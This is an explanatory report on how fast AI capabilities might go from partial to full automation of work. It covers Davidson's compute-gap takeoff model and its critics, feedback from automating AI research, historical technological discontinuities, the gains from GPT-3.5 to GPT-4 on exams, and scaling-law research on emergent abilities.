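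Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and thinks it could grow a hundredfold. A gap of four orders of magnitude would take about 5.7 years to cross at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. Even at the higher rate, takeoff would last less than a year only if the gap were under two orders of magnitude.

These growth rates depend heavily on spending. When Davidson made the estimate, the world spent around $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research, which is very little compared with the $10 trillion a year that 20%-AI could be worth. Davidson therefore assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending then rises much faster. Developers can also move a growing share of the world's chips into the largest training run, perhaps tripling that share every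 year until it reaches a practical limit.

In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson builds up the result in stages:

- With rising investment but no help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. A gap of four takes about eight years to cross. A gap of two takes only two or three, because the fast early phase covers much of it.
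- A fuller simulation, which includes more of the obstacles to spending money quickly, lengthens the eight years to about 12.
- Letting AI take over part of the research and part of the wider economy shortens the 12 years to about five.
- Running the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs gives a median of about three years. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5.

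Assuming that progress is continuous, Davidson gives takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 60% chance of lasting less than five. Davidson's overall distribution has the same three-year median as the simulated one but is wider, with a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance that it lasts more than 20. Davidson produced it by adjusting the simulation by eye for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in training and using new systems, both of which the model leaves out. These figures all assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and Davidson described them as "massively in flux".

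### Evidence for a wide or narrow gap

AI has very different strengths from people, which is the main reason to expect some tasks to need much more compute to automate than others. A task is easier for AI if there are many examples to learn from, answers are easy to check, it resembles predicting text, or mistakes do little harm. AI might automate a fifth of the economy's tasks by exploiting these advantages and still need far more compute for tasks that lack them.

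Davidson's most direct evidence comes from Lukas Finnveden, who extrapolated the scores of GPT-style models on a set of language tests. The easiest test reached 90% with about four to five orders of magnitude less compute than the hardest. Davidson reduces this gap to three orders of magnitude because newer training methods get more improvement from each increase in compute. He then adds two back because researchers had picked tests that were challenging for the models of the day, which narrows their range of difficulty, and because jobs vary much more than language tests.

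The method of training can widen the gap further. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had about as many adjustable connections as GPT-1 but took around 20,000 times as much computation to train. It was trained by reinforcement learning, so tasks that need this method could cross much later than tasks a model can learn from text. Some tasks may also require a model to work for a long time before it gets feedback. Getting feedback after a month instead of ten seconds would increase the computation needed for training by about five orders of magnitude.

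A comparison with human brains suggests a narrower gap. Davidson estimates that a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 such steps, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from being unable to do most jobs to being able to do nearly all of them. A model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, which ignores how uneven AI's strengths are.

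Practical obstacles to automating part of a job could narrow the gap too. In a toy case from the *Takeoff speeds report*, there are 100 basic tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and AI learns them one at a time in random order. Employers don't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks, because fitting it in before then is too awkward. On average, a job reaches that point when AI has learned about 89 of the 100 tasks, and AI can do the whole job only when it has learned almost all 100. Jobs therefore change very little for most of the process, and then they all change at about the same time. If the basic tasks were evenly spread over four orders of magnitude of compute, going from 89 tasks to 100 would take about eight months at fivefold growth a year.

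*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a set of comments on Davidson's work, objects to how Davidson combined this evidence. The gap should run from the easiest valuable task for AI to the hardest, so the reviewer doubts that progress within one field, such as the game of Go, is relevant. The brain comparison gives at best a minimum, because it leaves out the ways AI differs from people. Minimums shouldn't be averaged. If one argument implies a gap of at least two orders of magnitude and another implies at least four, the gap is at least four, and an average of three would contradict the second argument. The reviewer adds that the extra compute needed for reinforcement learning could come on top of the differences between language tasks, for a total of more than eight orders of magnitude.

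The *Takeoff speeds report* partly answers this objection. It acknowledges that progress within a field and comparisons between brains both underestimate the gap, and gives more weight to differences between fields. Its final estimate is still four, although the differences between fields suggested about five. The reviewer is right about averaging, so the best case for a number as low as four is that automating part of a job is difficult. Unlike the two underestimates, which only set a minimum, that difficulty is a reason to expect a smaller gap.

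### When AI research is one of the fields

So far effective compute has grown at a rate that doesn't depend on what AI can do. But AI research is also cognitive work, with its own crossing points somewhere on the list. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce as they improve, and the larger workforce then builds better systems.

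A simple model shows why it matters where AI research falls in the order of automation. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks in almost no time. Human researchers can then concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so automating half the tasks doubles the speed. Suppose also that the growth rate of effective compute is proportional to the speed of research, starting at fivefold a year, and that the gap to cross is four orders of magnitude. Without feedback from automation to research speed, crossing the gap takes 5.7 years.

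If f rises evenly from zero to one across the gap, the crossing time halves to 2.9 years, and the second half of the gap takes only a quarter of that time. If AI can already do half of AI research when it reaches 20% of the wider economy's tasks, and f rises evenly from there, the crossing takes 1.4 years. If AI can do none of the research until the middle of the gap, the crossing takes 4.3 years. The gap and the initial growth rate are the same in all these cases.

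The formula exaggerates the effect, because research also needs chips for experiments, and extra researchers can't make a training run finish sooner. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI does long tasks, includes this limit in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In this model, written by Thomas Kwa, research output depends on labour raised to a power α and on computing power raised to another power. Kwa assumes α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. With α at 0.25, automating 99% of the research tasks raises output about threefold rather than a hundredfold. The simple case in which f rises evenly then takes 4.6 years instead of 2.9. The effect is stronger in Davidson's simulations, where automation speeds up the crossing by about two and a half times.

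Feedback is strongest near the end of the gap because training an AI takes much more computation than running it. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes a calculation by Davidson in which a developer trains the first AGI over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run copies, enough for about 100 million AI researchers. If doubling the quality of AI software takes four million researcher-years by then, they could double it in about two weeks if the work divided perfectly, though Davidson allows about a month.

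Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because there is a lot of code to learn from, the work needs few physical steps, and AI researchers know their own tasks best. This assumption cuts the median simulated takeoff from about four years to about three. The research tasks themselves take longer to go from 20% to 100% automation, with a median of 4.3 years, because research has a head start on the rest of the economy. The reviewer adds that programs and test scores are easy to check automatically, but that AI research also seems to demand deep understanding and creativity, so part of it could be automated late.

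AI research may therefore have a wide spread of its own. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's standard set of tasks, compared with the roughly four times its author had expected. It also cites AI's growing usefulness in AI research as a reason to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

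Kwa's model assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which would make research 1.33 to 2 times as fast. These are educated guesses, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that data on the automation of AI research are still limited. It adds that much of the acceleration could happen inside AI companies before the wider economy uses the resulting systems. The change would then look sudden from outside, even if progress inside the companies had been smooth.

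### Criticism of the model's structure

Effective compute is only approximate when an algorithm's advantage depends on scale. The reviewer gives the example of transformers, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over an older design called the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. A similar change of design would contribute about 0.7 orders of magnitude more than the fixed multiplier in Davidson's model across a gap of four orders of magnitude in computation, so takeoff would be faster.

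The reviewer also objects that Davidson leaves out the delay between inventing a technique and using it. AI can speed up its own development without limit only if that delay shrinks towards zero, because a fixed wait before each improvement would cap the pace. Davidson accepts that the model ignores such delays. Davidson instead uses a smaller gap to account for practical difficulties in automating jobs, but the reviewer argues that this can give the right length for a takeoff but the wrong course.

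Another critic found that the model's code links early and late tasks in an odd way. Suppose the hardest tasks turn out to need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, while the requirement for 20%-AI stays the same. The code then cuts the compute needed to train AI that can do 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12, and investors take notice roughly two and a half years sooner. Davidson replies that if tasks are bunched together or spread out above the 20% mark, they are probably distributed the same way below it. That is a sensible default, but a shortage of training data for expert work could make the last tasks harder without making the first ones any easier.

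Davidson also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods. The reviewer thinks a single new technique might take AI most of the way to AGI within a few years, much as chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps, improved reasoning without a larger training run. Davidson considered a related argument based on how suddenly humans surpassed other animals. He judged that the argument was two to three times as likely to look convincing if a new technique could advance AI by orders of magnitude within months than if none could. He still made only a small adjustment, because human evolution is a single example and works differently from AI research. Alexander replies that a new approach could arrive at any level of compute, so a narrow gap isn't a good way to represent that possibility.

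The model is more robust to changes in its numbers. Most of the settings Alexander tried moved the date of AGI without removing the late surge in software progress. To remove the surge deliberately, Alexander had to assume that adding researchers barely helps, or that tasks AI can't do hold back almost everything else. However, a preset of conservative values also removed it, and Alexander couldn't tell which of them was responsible.

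### Newer versions of the estimate

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, keeps Davidson's gap but expresses it as a fraction of the distance from current training runs to AGI. A fraction of zero would mean that AI could automate nothing more until it could automate everything, while a fraction of one would mean that automation advanced steadily from today's level. *GATE* uses 0.52, partly because its compute trend would add five orders of magnitude in a decade, and other studies expect substantial automation by then. It estimates that AGI would take about 11 orders of magnitude more compute than current training runs, which makes the gap nearly six orders of magnitude, wider than Davidson's.

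Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. In the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, it grew about two and a half times a year. At twelvefold growth, four orders of magnitude take 3.7 years and six take 5.6, even before AI speeds up its own development. So even with a wider gap, takeoff can last about as long as Davidson first calculated.

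Kwa's model has an equivalent measure of spread instead of a separate gap. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, much like the one a bell curve of crossing points produces. Across Kwa's range of assumptions, going from 10% to 90% of tasks takes between 2.9 and eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute starts out growing about thirteenfold a year, so without feedback the crossing would take between 2.6 and 7.2 years. The width of this curve and how quickly software improvements become harder to find are the two assumptions that most affect the results. Kwa deliberately makes cautious choices, including that AI never quite reaches 100% of research tasks, and leaves out the possibility that superhuman research judgment would speed up takeoff.

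The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the gap with an extrapolation of the time horizon on coding tasks, and divides the automation of AI research into stages. AI first takes over all of a developer's coding. It then matches the best human researchers at "research taste", which means choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third stage, it improves itself without human researchers. The time between the first two milestones depends partly on how good AI's research taste is when it can do all the coding. That time is short if its taste is nearly as advanced as its coding, but longer if its taste lags far behind, because progress then relies on coding help alone while experiments wait for computing power.

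After that, each improvement in AI also improves its research taste, but further improvements get harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no increase in computing power. If the second is stronger, progress can stall until more chips arrive. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, there is a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance that it does so within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% to allow for factors outside the model, such as automated chip research and production.

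These odds cover a later period than Davidson's, starting when AI can already do all the coding and ending past AGI, with systems far better than people. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 1.5 years at full speed, meaning without regulation and with developers dividing their computing power as usual. It would take longer if developers moved more computing power from advancing AI to safety research.

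## Historical cases: past technologies and the GPT series

Davidson's and Kwa's estimates depend on guesses about how far apart the crossing points are. Past cases provide a rough check on those guesses by showing how often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends and how different skills changed when a developer replaced one general model with a better one.

### How often technologies jump

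AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a measure was at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and now reaches 800. It has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell outside it.

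Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. The jump in explosives was the most extreme in scale. Their power for a given weight had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then raised it more than 2,000-fold.

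Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large, robust jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend, although a trend had only about one such jump per thousand years. Grace, a lead author, had expected jumps to be rarer.

Even so, these frequencies are probably too high for technology in general. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts then informally picked cases that had usable data and seemed likely to contain a jump. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper limit, though it may also have missed some jumps in trends it followed for only a short period.

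Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped to reflect 16 years of gradual improvement in aeroplanes.

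Intercontinental missiles are a similar case. Grace argues that someone following rocket development could have predicted the jump in transatlantic speed. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Since rockets were improving faster than planes, the transatlantic speed record was bound to jump once rockets had the range.

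### The choice of measure

A technology can be far ahead of the trend on one measure but not on another. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, this was equivalent to more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but a message longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The choice of trend line matters as much. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed the steeper curve that fits British warships of the period.

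Because progress can be measured in many ways, someone who wants to find smooth progress can usually find a measure that shows it. AI Impacts lists eight ways to measure progress in cotton gins alone, including output per worker, cost and the number of injuries. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander summarises Yudkowsky's version of this objection, that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to graph, even if it did not look gradual at the time. Governments can't use a smooth trend to prepare if people only find it ten years later.

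The same freedom makes it easy to find jumps. AI Impacts gives the example of seltzer deliveries to one street, which would jump in the week a household discovered a cheap shop. The group left out measures like that. Among the trends it kept, those in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while all the others had 0.7. Measures closer to a technology's main purpose were smoother. This partly answers the objection, because it favours choosing a measure that people were already trying to improve. For takeoff, that would be something like the share of cognitive work AI can do, but nobody has a long record of it.

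Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of more than ten years. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in an image recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

These two smooth trends are less reassuring than they sound, because AI now progresses so much in a year. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, ten years of progress is nearly 11 orders of magnitude, which is about how far *GATE* puts AGI from current training runs. If a developer went from today's systems to AGI in a single step, AI Impacts' method would therefore record a jump of only about ten years, barely enough for the study to count. The study is good evidence that advances worth a century of earlier progress are unusual, but poor evidence about whether AI could change the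 world within a year. It also examines one measure at a time, so it doesn't test whether many fields can advance together.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT models are the closest historical case of many fields improving at the same time. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable connections in the network) and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes. The two were otherwise similar, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). GPT-2 could already do some tasks without specific training for them, and GPT-3 could learn many more from a few examples in its instructions.

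On some tasks, GPT-3 beat specialized systems that had been trained on far more examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-3 did not beat such systems on others, including SQuAD2, a test of reading comprehension. One larger training run had improved a wide range of skills, but not all to the same level.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, all on the same amount of text. The smallest had 125 million parameters, one was about as large as GPT-2, and three more were between that size and the full model. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with each increase in size, so the improvement between GPT-2's size and GPT-3's was gradual, although the public saw only a single hundredfold increase in size. Individual abilities can still appear abruptly without this showing in the average.

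OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on 34 exams and contests written for people, which OpenAI had not specifically trained the model to take. On multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the post-trained version, so the gains seem to come mainly from pretraining. Because some of the questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower result. Exams may still resemble the training text more than real work does.

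The table shows the approximate percentile each model reached among human test takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 10th | 90th |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admissions) | 25th | 80th |
| LSAT (law school admissions) | 40th | 88th |
| SAT Reading and Writing (college admissions) | 87th | 93rd |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | Below 5th | Below 5th |

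Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, results rose by 80 percentile points in one field and not at all in another. Some of this difference comes from the tests, since GPT-3.5 already had top marks in subjects such as art history and psychology and GPT-4 could not score higher. But that doesn't explain the results in writing or programming. Even within mathematics, the score rose from the lowest mark to the second highest on a calculus exam but fell from 36 to 30 out of 150 on a contest for secondary-school students.

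The most famous of these results, GPT-4's 90th percentile score on the bar exam, was also too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this percentile matches figures from a February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates had already failed in July. Martínez puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time candidates, and the 45th of those who passed. Its essays scored only at about the 15th percentile of those who passed, and even that figure is uncertain because the graders had no official marking guide. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result, with GPT-4 answering about 76% of questions correctly.

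The corrected figures still show a very large jump, since GPT-3.5 is at the 2nd percentile or lower in every comparison. Martínez estimates that about 93% of first-time candidates score between 220 and 350 points. GPT-4 scored 298 and GPT-3.5 scored 213, a difference of 85 points, or about two thirds of that range. The human range on this exam was therefore narrow enough for one new model to cross much of it. Percentiles also make the crossing look more sudden than it was, because ten extra points move a candidate up by about two percentile points near the bottom of the scale but by 11 or 12 near the middle, where most people are. An AI that gained points at a constant rate would seem to speed up as it passed the average candidate.

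Competitive programming and contest mathematics were two of GPT-4's worst subjects, but they are now among the best for today's far more capable models. The fields where AI lags at one time are therefore not always the last to reach a given threshold. Both subjects have answers that a machine can check, which suits newer post-training methods.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AI advanced far in Go while its abilities in other fields stayed the same. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. It first learned from records of human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Both programs could only play Go.

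AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used one design for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's strength did not come from searching faster.

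AlphaZero was general in a different sense from GPT-3. DeepMind applied one method to several games but trained a separate network for each, so learning shogi did not improve the network that played chess. With a language model, one training run produces a single network that has all the skills. AlphaZero's method also needed exact rules and a clear winner, which most jobs lack.

Some people argue that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system. AI Impacts replies that this would tell us little unless people had already been trying to improve that ability, which the group hadn't investigated. It adds that one such case among many areas of AI progress would hardly make jumps more likely elsewhere.

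AlphaGo and AlphaZero show that AI can pass the best humans in a field quickly, but they aren't evidence that other fields will follow. The GPT models are good evidence that gains can span many fields. How abrupt their progress looks depends largely on whether one measures it by OpenAI's release dates.

### Release dates and progress inside companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, in November 2022, and GPT-4 less than four months later. The company had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Between the two releases, the bar exam performance of publicly available AI rose from the bottom few per cent of candidates to above the average. The length of that interval reflects when OpenAI chose to release its models, and provides almost no evidence of how fast they were improving.

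OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's performance in advance. Shortly after the training run began, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It predicted success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Neither forecast covered law or medicine, and OpenAI says that some abilities remained hard to predict, so the company could still have been surprised by the model's performance in particular fields.

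Whether such a release counts as a discontinuity depends on which earlier system it is compared with. In a reply quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace explains that the term usually means one system doing much better than a previous one, and that jumps during a single system's training matter only if they lead to such a gap between systems. For the public, the previous system is the last one released, but for the developer it may be a recent test model, so the same release can be a discontinuity for the public but not for the developer.

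People outside the company still get some warning, however, because anyone can test the models that are already public. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave GPT-3.5 a full practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section. The model got 50.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and reached the passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. The right answer was among its top two choices out of four 71% of the time. From these results, Bommarito and Katz concluded that a language model would soon pass the section, and GPT-4 did so within a few months.

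## Scaling experiments: whether more compute lifts all abilities smoothly

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's overall loss from far smaller training runs, but not how well the model would do at law or medicine. Researchers have studied this gap by training many models that differ in size, data or training method and testing them on a range of tasks. The results help show whether abilities rise together and whether each rises gradually or jumps.

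### A smooth average

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. The most widely used version, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) give it in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other values from experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because no model can predict text perfectly. Training compute is proportional to N times D, since the network has to process all the text. If a developer splits its compute between N and D so as to minimize loss, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b were both 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce that part by about 29%.

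*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that loss has followed curves like this over more than seven orders of magnitude. The curves' exact values are harder to estimate. An influential 2020 study concluded that developers should enlarge their models much faster than their training data, and as a result early language models got too little text for their size. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues say small experiments are unreliable in large part because their training settings are poorly tuned. They couldn't estimate a scaling law reliably when they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Even then, they advise care in extrapolating from tiny models, because small errors compound.

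An average over so much text can also hide sudden changes in single tasks. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare performance on a single task to one day's weather, which is harder to predict than a season's. If one word in 100,000 of the text were the answer to a sum, a model could go from failing at arithmetic to doing it perfectly and the average would hardly change.

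Loss still predicts task performance well when the training data stay the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. Scores on eight of the tests rose steadily from the start. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. Two of those four tests used exam questions from many subjects and two used mathematical word problems, with one of each kind in English and one in Chinese.

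This is some of the most direct experimental support for the idea that different abilities arrive together, since exam questions and word problems are both hard but otherwise have little in common. But the Chinese word problems are translated from the English ones, and each exam collection averages over many subjects, which hides any differences among them. The shared threshold is also only the loss at which models begin to beat guessing, and they could still match a professional at very different losses in each subject.

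### Abilities that appear abruptly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, performance stays near chance as compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rises well above chance.

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, give GPT-3's skill at adding three-digit numbers as one example. Versions with fewer than six billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's language model Gopher showed a similar jump on the English exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. Every version with fewer than six billion parameters scored below 30%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%. These curves have very few points near the jump, so they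 could look less sharp if the developers had trained more sizes in between.

Failure at one scale also does not always predict failure at a larger one. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning in context, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the change they had proposed.

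Wei and colleagues list the compute at which various tasks first became possible for models given only a few examples in the prompt. The figures range from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for recognising toxic comments to 2.5 × 10^24 for the word-meaning test, a span of about 2.3 orders of magnitude. They come from different families of models and again concern beating chance, so they only roughly indicate how far apart the points at which models reach human level on different tasks might be.

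### What the scoring contributes

Many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make this case in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* A model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

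probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

With ten tokens, steady progress on each token looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% |

If we count wrong tokens, a fairly good model gets better, but if we give credit only for perfect answers, the same model goes from nearly always failing to succeeding most of the time. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would most likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

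Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. By choosing a strict enough scoring rule, they also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

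The formula is an approximation, as its authors acknowledge, because mistakes in neighbouring tokens aren't independent. A year earlier, Wei's group had also considered whether scoring explained the jumps. On six tasks with apparent jumps, models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. The group still thought harsh scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Smooth improvement in the probabilities also doesn't show when the scores will start to rise.

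Du and colleagues found that some jumps remain when the measure changes. On their exam questions, both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error in a model's probabilities, improved before that point. They argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. For instance, a model that spreads probability more evenly across the options can improve its score without answering more questions correctly. The dispute therefore depends partly on which smooth measure reflects real skill.

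Luck in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, then tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore get a smooth curve or a sudden jump by chance. If the share of successful runs rises gradually with size, a jump between single runs doesn't reflect a jump in the underlying trend. Large developers can rarely afford to repeat their biggest runs, so a jump of this kind could surprise them.

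### When only a perfect answer is useful

Partial credit shows that a skill is improving, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit out of ten is still useless. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For an employer who needs 90%, the model would go from unusable to usable, although its reliability on each step rose by less than one percentage point.

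In other tasks, even occasional success is valuable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never fails, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative at almost any success rate. The same smooth improvement could therefore affect science early but aviation late and suddenly.

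Schaeffer's formula can also be used to work out how the length of a job affects the timing. Taking logarithms gives

−log(success on the job) = number of steps × −log(success on one step)

Suppose the last term halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Raising success on the job from 10% to 90% requires the left side to fall about 22-fold, which takes about 4.5 orders of magnitude of compute. A thousand-step job needs the same increase as a ten-step job, but goes through the rise about 6.6 orders of magnitude later. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, each job takes about four years to go from 10% to 90%. A single release as far ahead of its predecessor as GPT-3 was of GPT-2 would raise success on a job from 10% to about 67%.

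On these assumptions, all-or-nothing work widens the spread of crossing points, because long jobs lag far behind short ones. Jobs of similar length could cross together, even in unrelated fields. The calculation probably overstates the delay for long jobs, since a system that checks its work can catch mistakes before they ruin the result.

### How well researchers can predict task performance

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, models got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, varied too much to tell, or improved abruptly. Small differences in method changed the results. Performance on one test of common sense was erratic in one study but followed a smooth curve in another that used a different setup,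 including a different number of answer choices. On a reading test, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

Later work has had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute. Their formula, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, is

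−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is training compute and each test has its own A and α. This has the same form as the calculation for multi-step jobs, although they chose it because it fitted their data. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and estimated the values from the smaller runs. They then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The average error was two percentage points, with a low of 0.5 on a set of science questions and a high of 5.6 on mathematical word problems.

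These forecasts are good, but they cover only a factor of 6.7, which is less than one order of magnitude and equals about nine months of progress at twelvefold annual growth. Estimates of the gap between partial and full automation are four or more orders of magnitude. Small models also already do better than chance on these tests, so the method doesn't show when a model will begin to do something it can't do at all.

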